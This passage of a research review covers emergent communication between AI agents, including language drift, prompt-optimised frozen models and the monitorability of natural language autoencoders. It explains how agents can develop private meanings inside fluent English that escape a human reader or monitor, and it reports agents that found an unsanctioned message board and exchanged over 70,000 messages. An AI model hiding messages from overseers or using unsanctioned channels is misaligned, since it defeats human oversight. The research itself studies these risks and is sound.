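| Random symbols | 5.50 |

The best emergent code provided about half the benefit of Chinese, the best human language, while the others provided about a quarter and did no better than brackets. The best code came from an ordinary referential game about abstract objects with 12 attributes, played with 100 symbols and long messages. Codes about photographs, or about concepts shared by several pictures, scored no better than the code from a toy game with six symbols.

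One of the codes that scored 5.36 on XferBench came from a reconstruction game that the agents had barely learned to play. They rebuilt the whole object in 0.014% of rounds and got 24% of the attributes right, compared with 13% for guessing. This code scored as well as the one from Yao and colleagues, whose agents probably succeeded more than 90% of the time. XferBench measures how useful a code is as training data, so a code can get a typical score even if agents can hardly communicate with it.

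*ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collected and compared 73 sets of messages from seven published systems, including referential games, navigation and Werewolf. Half the sets used ten or fewer different symbols. Most scored slightly better than no first training stage and far worse than human text. The lowest-scoring set came from a navigation game and consisted almost entirely of two repeated symbols, yet its agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. Larger populations and games about shared concepts, which researchers had introduced for other purposes, did not appreciably change the score.

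ELCC lets researchers look for patterns across very different games. But it contains messages without their meanings, so they can't use it to measure compositionality.

### The most human-like codes so far

Researchers usually choose a game's vocabulary size and other settings somewhat arbitrarily. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) instead used a program to search for the settings that gave the best XferBench score in a basic referential game with Gumbel-Softmax training. Over more than 1,100 runs, the program varied the vocabulary size, message length, network size, number of attributes and other settings.

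The best results came from much larger vocabularies than researchers normally use. Agents in the top run had 9,721 symbols available, and the best codes typically used about 1,000. Longer training and more varied objects also helped. The three best codes scored better than Hindi and every earlier emergent code in the comparison, but remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic.

Outperforming Hindi on XferBench means less than it seems to, because the benchmark limits the number of tokens and its Hindi model therefore learned from much less language. The tokenizer needed 2.1 million tokens for a Hindi text, compared with 900,000 for the same text in French and 470,000 in Mandarin.

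The best codes also clearly differed from human languages in how often each symbol appeared. In human text, a few words are very common and a long tail of others are rare, whereas in these codes many symbols were about equally common and the rest almost never appeared. Boldt and Mortensen had partly expected this, since every combination of attributes was equally likely in the game. Searching for codes that do well on one score doesn't necessarily make them more like human language in other respects.

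The researchers also looked for simpler explanations of the score. Codes with more unpredictable symbols (higher entropy) tended to score better, with a correlation of −0.57, as did codes from more successful agents, with a correlation of −0.40. Searching for high entropy alone produced good codes but not the best ones. High entropy seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a good score.

### Finding word-like units

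Scoring a whole corpus doesn't show whether its messages contain anything like words. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) introduced CSAR, an algorithm that looks for morphemes, the smallest pieces of messages that have their own meaning. It works on emergent codes and human languages, as long as each message comes with a list of its meanings.

CSAR calculates the mutual information between every possible piece and every possible meaning, picks the strongest pair, removes it from the corpus and repeats the process. Suppose "s" goes with a square, "st" with a crossed square and "ct" with a crossed circle. If the algorithm first pairs "t" with the cross and removes both, "s" is left with the square and "c" with the circle.

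On English text, CSAR matched "ed" at the end of a word with the past tense and "stop sign" with pictures of stop signs. In one emergent code, it matched the symbol 32 with "circle", the pair 3, 6 with "not gray", and the sequence 6, 12, 6, 12 with "green or yellow". Unlike ASRD, CSAR doesn't require symbols to stay in fixed positions. On artificial test languages, it made more mistakes when the corpus was small, when units shared symbols, or when one unit had several meanings at once. Emergent codes may well have these properties, and nobody has a correct list of their morphemes to check the results against.

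### Language drift

Engineers who want agents to talk with people can start from human language instead of hoping that a code the agents invent will come to resemble it. They can then use game rewards to train the agents to use that language for a purpose. Because the reward depends only on whether the agents succeed in the game, their language can move away from human usage, a problem called language drift.

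*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses "structural" for learning from human text and "functional" for learning from reward. It compares ways of combining the two in a game where a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener guesses which one. Each speaker trained with a program as its listener, and the researchers then collected 400 guesses from people for each speaker.

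| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, with reward used only to choose among them | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that learned from reward alone was the best partner for its own listener, but people could only guess what it meant. Surprisingly, adding reward to a speaker's English training usually made the speaker worse at communicating with people. The exception was a speaker whose captioning network stayed fixed. It generated 20 captions for the target and learned from reward which one to send. This kept its English intact but limited it to captions the network could generate.

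The researchers distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the language stops being grammatical. Without a penalty, one speaker ended up repeating the word "camping". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is correct English and true of the picture, but the trained listener takes it to mean something a person would not. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. Its partner still chose the right picture, presumably because the two had settled on an extra meaning for the sentence.

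To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. When they used reward to train only the choice of caption, the trained listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When they also used reward to adjust how both agents processed images, the listener improved to 96% while people fell to 88%. Two agents can therefore develop a partly private code while using grammatical English, so a grammar check would not detect it.

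Drift requires a listener that can change along with the speaker. The researchers also trained speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from helpful human captions. This raised success with people from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the drift penalty, but made little difference for the speaker in the last row of the table (86% to 87%). Success fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together, so a fixed listener doesn't completely prevent drift.

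Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared agents that learned from human data before playing with one another with agents that did the reverse. Starting with human data worked better, and the researchers concluded that inventing a code first brings no benefit if the goal is to use a human language.

### The Facebook negotiation agents

The best-known case of language drift comes from a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Their agents first learned to imitate these conversations, then bargained with each other for reward. When both agents kept learning as they bargained, their language diverged from English, so the researchers let only one agent learn and kept its partner fixed as a model of how people negotiate.

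The researchers had changed a training setting because they wanted agents that could bargain with people, and their paper explained this weeks before the press coverage that summer. Many headlines nonetheless said that Facebook had shut down an AI system after it invented its own language, and some suggested that the engineers had panicked. Press reports quoted some of the odd exchanges, including "balls have zero to me to me to me".

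The phrase looks like structural drift, which is unsurprising when agents are rewarded for negotiating a good deal but not for grammar. The repeated words may have carried information about the deal, but confirming this would have required changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent responded differently.

### Simulations and the origin of human language

Some researchers hope that emergent codes can help explain how human language began, since nobody can observe that process directly. Other evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people invent codes, and from Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed after a school brought them together. Simulations are useful because researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time. In their review of applications, Boldt and Mortensen distinguish explaining the origin of language from producing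 a human-like code. Simulations meant to explain the origin of language need conditions that resemble those of early humans, while engineers who only want a human-like code can use whatever conditions work.

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) argue that simulations with neural agents have not fully reproduced two findings from experiments with people: structured codes help people describe new things, and larger groups develop more structured codes. They suggest this may be because most agents have ample memory and a permanent role as either speaker or listener, while people have limited memory and alternate between the two roles.

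Several of the experiments described earlier add such limits, with mixed results. Penalizing effort led agents to use shorter messages for common things, introducing new learners made codes more regular, and taking turns helped agents agree on symbols. But enlarging the population did little to increase agreement, and removing an agent's memory did not reliably produce a compositional code.

These replies answer the objection that neural agents can't develop human-like features, but they are weaker evidence about how human language developed, because the researchers knew which feature they wanted and could adjust the agents' limits until it appeared. Quirks of neural networks can also distort the comparison. Agents first used long messages for common things because of a quirk of untrained receivers, and there is no reason to think early humans shared it. Better evidence would come from setting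 an agent's memory or learning speed to match measurements of people, then predicting the result of a new human experiment.

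## Experiments with pretrained language models

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights. A pretrained language model has learned from a huge amount of human text, so it can name colors, count and follow instructions before a game begins. Researchers now use such models as senders and receivers in the same kinds of games, which changes what can be learned from the games.

### What still counts as emergent

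A symbol may already mean something to a pretrained model. If the channel allows the word "red", two models can interpret it the same way before they play any rounds. Most researchers therefore use made-up words or arbitrary letters, but they still usually describe the objects in English, so the models start with the concepts that the code has to express.

The models also adapt differently, because in most of these experiments they are frozen, meaning their weights never change. A frozen model can learn from a round only if the result affects its prompt, the text it reads before it responds. The program can add recent rounds to the prompt, let the model keep notes, or have another model rewrite its instructions. These agents choose messages and receive rewards, but nobody trains them in the usual sense to earn those rewards.

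Boldt and Mortensen define the field as the study of language-like systems that emerge "de novo" through deep reinforcement learning. Frozen language models meet neither condition. A particular code can still meet Lazaridou and Baroni's requirement that its symbols have no prior meanings or rules of use. For example, a model's training does not determine whether "wipisu" names one orange square or three blue circles. Such a code is a new convention between partners that already have a language, much like a nickname among friends. *GlossoGen* (2026) discusses research on such conventions alongside older work on networks trained from scratch.

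### Learning made-up words

*Searching for Structure* describes a game with 27 objects, which varied in shape, color and number. Each had a made-up name, such as "watopo", and the names followed no pattern. Two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B each got a list of 15 objects and their names. They then took turns naming an object for the other to identify, and a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Each name a model produced replaced the old one in that model's list.

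Over 15 simulations, the models succeeded in about 70% of the first 30 rounds and 75% of the last 30, which was not a significant increase. The names did become more regular, with similar objects getting more similar names. They also became longer, whereas people in comparable experiments tend to shorten theirs.

The naming procedure may explain more of the added structure than communication does. When a model had to name an object, the program removed that object from its list, so the model had to work out a name from the names of other objects. Even without communication, this favors names built from reusable parts.

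The models also gave many objects the same name. When they named all 27 objects at the end, on average only 62% of the names were distinct. In the most structured vocabulary, for example, "ginupepi" meant two copies of a certain shape in any of the three colors. The researchers then passed vocabularies through six chains of eight generations. The names became much easier to learn, but success did not improve, and the share of distinct names fell from 71% to 52%. Topographic similarity did not rise significantly, even though each generation passed on only the more regular of its two vocabularies.

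Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, repeated the game with people. Fifteen pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first set of rounds to 80% in the last. Another 15 people played with the language model and did worse, at 66%, but still far better than chance. The researchers had told everyone that their partner was human, and nine of these 15 believed it.

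At the end, 84% of the human pairs' names were distinct. Some people used repetition to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like people's than models', with shorter and more varied names. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. However, the person produced half the names in each mixed game, which may explain some of the resemblance.

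People also had to remember the original names, and after practice they reproduced only 10% of them exactly. The model had the whole list in its prompt and reproduced 45%. It had a further advantage because it read the text as tokens, with the attributes given as English words and the made-up names already divided into pieces, so it only had to match the words with the pieces.

### Five kinds of memory

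*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman et al., 2026) tested whether the way models store past rounds affects the code they develop. Two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, one for each combination of two colors, two shapes and two sizes. The sender and receiver saw the same four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Each message had three symbols from a vocabulary of three, which allows 27 messages. In all five designs, both models saw the results of the last 20 rounds, and four of the designs added another form of memory.

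| Added memory | Success in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Shared table of codes that had worked, compiled by the program | 83% |
| None | 66% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65% |
| Private list with ten slots, edited one slot at a time | 53% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46% |

These are averages of three runs. The researchers then varied the channel for two of the designs, the private notebook and no added memory. With 25 possible messages, the success rate was 0.867 with the notebook and 0.747 without it. The notebook result varied little between its three runs, and the researchers call it the most reliable coordination in the study. They did not test the shared table with 25 messages, so the result doesn't show that the notebook is better.

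Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than the number of available messages, but message format seems to matter at least as much as memory. Each of the 25 messages consisted of two symbols from a vocabulary of five. Changing from three-symbol to two-symbol messages raised the success rate with the notebook by about 21 percentage points, while adding the notebook to the two-symbol game raised the success rate by 12 points.

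With exactly eight messages for the eight objects, both designs averaged 54% success over eight runs, though some runs went fairly well and others got stuck. When two objects came to share a message early on, another message was left unused. Fixing this required both models to assign the unused message to the same object, which they rarely did. With 64 messages, success was 76% with the notebook and 58% without it. Showing the models 40 recent rounds instead of 20 did not help the design without the notebook, although the researchers ran that comparison only once.

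Even the best codes were mostly lists of names for whole objects. When agents had 25 messages and a notebook, topographic similarity averaged 0.10. Most senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects, which reduces accuracy only slightly in this game. If two pairs of objects each share a message and the other four objects have their own, the receiver has to guess only when both members of the target's pair are among the candidates, so it can still be right 89% of the time overall. Some senders also reassigned a message to a different object late in the game, so what the receiver had learned about that message no longer applied.

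The prompts told the sender to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different objects. Urn learners in Lewis's game have to learn to do both by trial and error, whereas the models in this experiment only had to settle on which code to use for each object.

### Rewriting the prompts

Two copies of one model may understand each other because they are identical. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, avoided this by pairing GLM-5 as the sender with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Neither model's weights changed. Each player had its own optimizer, which periodically used a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read that player's rounds and propose a better prompt. The optimizer kept the new prompt if it scored well on test rounds.

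In the first game, an object was a string of four letters, such as "zjvx", with eight possible values for each letter. Messages had 12 symbols from a vocabulary of two, or exactly three symbols for each letter, so there were as many possible messages as objects (4,096). The receiver chose among eight candidates, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for this game, because a receiver can do better without knowing which block of symbols stands for which letter. If a code gives each letter its own block, the message for an object that repeats a letter also repeats a block. The receiver can then rule out candidates with a different pattern of repetition. Anand and colleagues calculated that this strategy alone would succeed 59% of the time. The table shows success rates on objects that the players had never used.

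| Prompts | Recent rounds hidden | Recent rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Optimized with recent rounds hidden | 45% | not tested |
| Optimized with recent rounds visible | 91% | 89% |

The players needed to see recent rounds to develop the code, but they could use it afterwards without seeing them, because the optimizers had written it into both prompts. Anyone can read and check the code in those prompts, which is rarely possible when a code is stored in a network's weights.

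Both prompts contained the same code, which numbered the eight letters and wrote each number in binary. Lewis had suggested that people might settle on a code because it stands out as the obvious choice, and binary numbers are an obvious choice for a model trained on human text. The same third model also wrote both prompts. The players needed evidence from the game, since optimization without it led to only 45% success. But the regular structure of the code may have come largely from prior knowledge. Anand and colleagues say their experiments don't settle how much of it did.

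In the second game, objects had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had eight binary symbols. Three letters need nine symbols if each has its own block, so a letter-by-letter code doesn't fit. A code for the whole object does, because there are 216 objects and 256 messages. For example, the players can treat the letters as digits in base six. If k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, then "kbq" is

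$$3 \times 36 + 5 \times 6 + 4 = 142,$$

which is 10001110 in binary.

With the original setup, the players succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 6%. When the researchers gave the receiver the rule, it was right 97% of the time, so its difficulty was in discovering the rule. A receiver learns little about this code from a single letter, and its record of the last 19 rounds contained only about one success on average.

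The researchers changed the setup by penalizing sender prompts that used one message for several objects, keeping successful rounds in the receiver's record for longer, and optimizing the sender first. The sender settled on the rule in four of seven attempts. With one of these senders, the receiver learned the whole rule in only one of ten runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that rewrote the prompts, the receiver learned the whole rule in all four runs and averaged 87% on new objects. The outcome depended heavily on the model rewriting the prompts, which never played the game, so the code is hard to attribute to the two players alone.

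### Shorter descriptions

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave models that process both images and text a referential game with ten pictures. The senders described the target either in ordinary English or in a concise language they had to invent for those pictures. On pictures of flags, descriptions of about ten characters led to 89% success in GPT-4o's invented language and 79% in English. The invented language also did better than English on everyday photographs, but not consistently on computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

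GPT-4o sometimes made up words without being asked. When it had to describe a picture in a single English word, 46% of its words for flags and 14% of its words for photographs were new, including "Surfdog" for a photograph. Another model, Qwen2-VL, invented none. Models and people who didn't know an invented language generally understood it less well.

The character counts overstate the gain in efficiency because they cover only the descriptions, not the dictionary that the sender wrote first and could share with the receiver. GPT-4o's dictionary had about 11 entries for the ten pictures. A dictionary saves effort if the players use it many times, but these players moved on to new pictures after each round. The sender also created the language in one step from instructions, so the experiment shows that models can design a code but not that one develops through repeated play.

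Success in such games also doesn't show that two partners have formed a convention, because models with similar training may describe a picture in the same way from the start. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that models that handle images and text can succeed without forming "conceptual pacts", agreements with a particular partner about what to call something.

### A test that excludes pretrained models

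*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether two agents can invent a way to communicate quantities. A speaker sees a picture of objects, either single or arranged in rows and columns. It sends up to eight characters, chosen from A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and *, and a listener uses them to pick the matching picture. The final test includes new kinds of objects and larger numbers. The rules exclude models trained on human language or mathematics, because such models could already count.

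Ten pairs of people scored 87% on the final test, while the best of the trained networks scored 72%. That network was a single system that learned to rebuild pictures from strings of symbols, not a pair of separate agents. The comparison also favors people, who could already count and multiply. Cooper and Cooper chose familiar characters partly to help the human participants. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore reflect knowledge that the networks weren't allowed under the rules.

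### Exchanging the meanings of words

Pretrained models can also make an emergent code look like ordinary English. One example is the natural language autoencoder, which works on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A second model describes an activation in English, and a third tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. These two models learn together to make the reconstruction close to the original. This is a reconstruction game with English sentences as messages, and researchers hope that people can read the sentences to monitor the first model.

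Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a good reconstruction does not show that the descriptions mean what a reader takes them to mean. For example, a describer might correctly label one activation "trademarks" and another "copyright", after the conversations they came from, and a reconstructor might turn each label back into the right activation. If the two words are swapped in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts, the reconstructions are just as good, but both labels are now wrong.

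| Conversation | Original description | Description after the exchange | Reconstruction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademarks | "trademarks" | "copyright" | Trademark activation |
| Copyright | "copyright" | "trademarks" | Copyright activation |

Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person who reads the new descriptions is now wrong both times.

The general proof works in the same way. Let $D$ be the describer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any rule that replaces each text with a different one without merging any two. The new describer applies $\sigma$ after $D$, and the new reconstructor undoes $\sigma$ before applying $R$:

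$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ D) = R \circ D.$$

The two systems produce identical reconstructions, so any score based only on the reconstructions is identical too. A reader's accuracy can differ between them, because it depends on whether the reader and the describer give words the same meanings. Similarly, Lewis's two signaling systems both always succeed, although the meanings of A and B are reversed between them.

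The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders exchange meanings. The models first learn from English explanations written by another language model, so they are likely to start with ordinary meanings. Denamganaï also notes that, among the systems training tends to produce, those that reconstruct better could still be more readable. But one of the cited experiments suggests that readability can fall while reconstruction stays almost as good. Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder with implausible explanations, and its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the standard version. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

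### What readers learned from the descriptions

Denamganaï then tested existing autoencoders for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Readers picked the true statement about a conversation from up to nine candidates. In one test, the false candidates described other conversations. In the other, they were copies of the true statement with one or two claims changed. The score is the average share of false candidates that the reader ranked below the true one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

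Some candidates may look more plausible than others regardless of the evidence, so Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation as a baseline. The gain is how far the right evidence raises a reader's score from that baseline toward a perfect score. These are the results for Qwen's autoencoder.

| Reader and evidence | Other conversations | Changed claims | Baseline for changed claims | Gain | Gain when the true statement is reworded |
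|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 0.806 | 0.445 | 0.323 | 18.1% | 7.3% |

The descriptions were usually good enough to identify the conversation, but did little to help readers tell true claims from false ones. The reconstructors' gains largely disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true statement, so they had probably responded to its wording more than its meaning. The language model that read the description kept its small gain, which was about 25% for Gemma's autoencoder.

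Denamganaï had removed altered statements that a judge with the transcript did not reject, which partly explains the near-perfect result for the transcript. The result still shows that the conversations contained the information that readers of the descriptions lacked.

If private meanings had caused the problem, the reconstructor trained with the describer should have interpreted its descriptions better than an outside reconstructor. For descriptions from Qwen's autoencoder, Gemma's reconstructor did at least as well as Qwen's own. For descriptions from Gemma's autoencoder, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, but only with the original wording. Private meanings can therefore make a description harder for an outside reconstructor to interpret, but they don't explain why both autoencoders failed on details.

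Denamganaï suspects that the problem comes from the training game. The game rewards a description for leading back to the right activation but doesn't require it to rule out a similar but false statement. A description can therefore omit a detail that barely changes the activation, or get it wrong, and lose little reward.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions conveyed a fact that the transcript didn't reveal. The monitored model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also asked the same questions without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of this information from them.

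### Whether starting from nothing is still useful

Pretrained models weaken the practical case for agents that invent a language from nothing. Chen and colleagues write that problems with grounding, generalization and scale in emergent language research led researchers to try language models, which already share English. Such models can also develop a compact code quickly, as they did within 1,200 rounds in Anand and colleagues' easier game. Graesser and colleagues' agents each needed at least 150,000 games, though the tasks were different.

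This argument is much weaker for research into how communication can begin. A pretrained model already has concepts of numbers and colors and the idea that things have names, so experiments with it can't show how agents would develop a code without them. That is why Cooper and Cooper exclude such models, and why experiments like those of Toquebiau and colleagues are still needed. Even in those experiments, a pretrained vision model called DINOv2 converted the images of faces and everyday scenes into numbers, so the agents didn't have to learn to process these images from scratch.

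The other view is that pretrained agents make the field's tests more useful, because people can easily assume that an English sentence means what it appears to mean, while nobody assumes without checking that a symbol such as 5747 means "bear". Denamganaï's baseline with the wrong evidence works much like shuffling messages among rounds. Exchanging the reconstructors resembles Wu and Xiao's test, which paired senders with receivers from other training runs. The baseline and the exchange both revealed problems that the reconstruction score could not.

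Such tests are also increasingly needed in practice. Anand and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which supposedly isolated agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The two views are compatible, because engineers can build agents on language models and still use tests from the older research to find out what the agents' messages convey.

Some of those tests need changes for pretrained models. With small networks, researchers can train a second pair without a channel as a baseline. They can block the channel between pretrained models too, but they can't easily remove what the models already have in common. Baselines for these models therefore have to account for shared knowledge and clever guessing, as Anand and colleagues' 59% baseline did for repeated letters.
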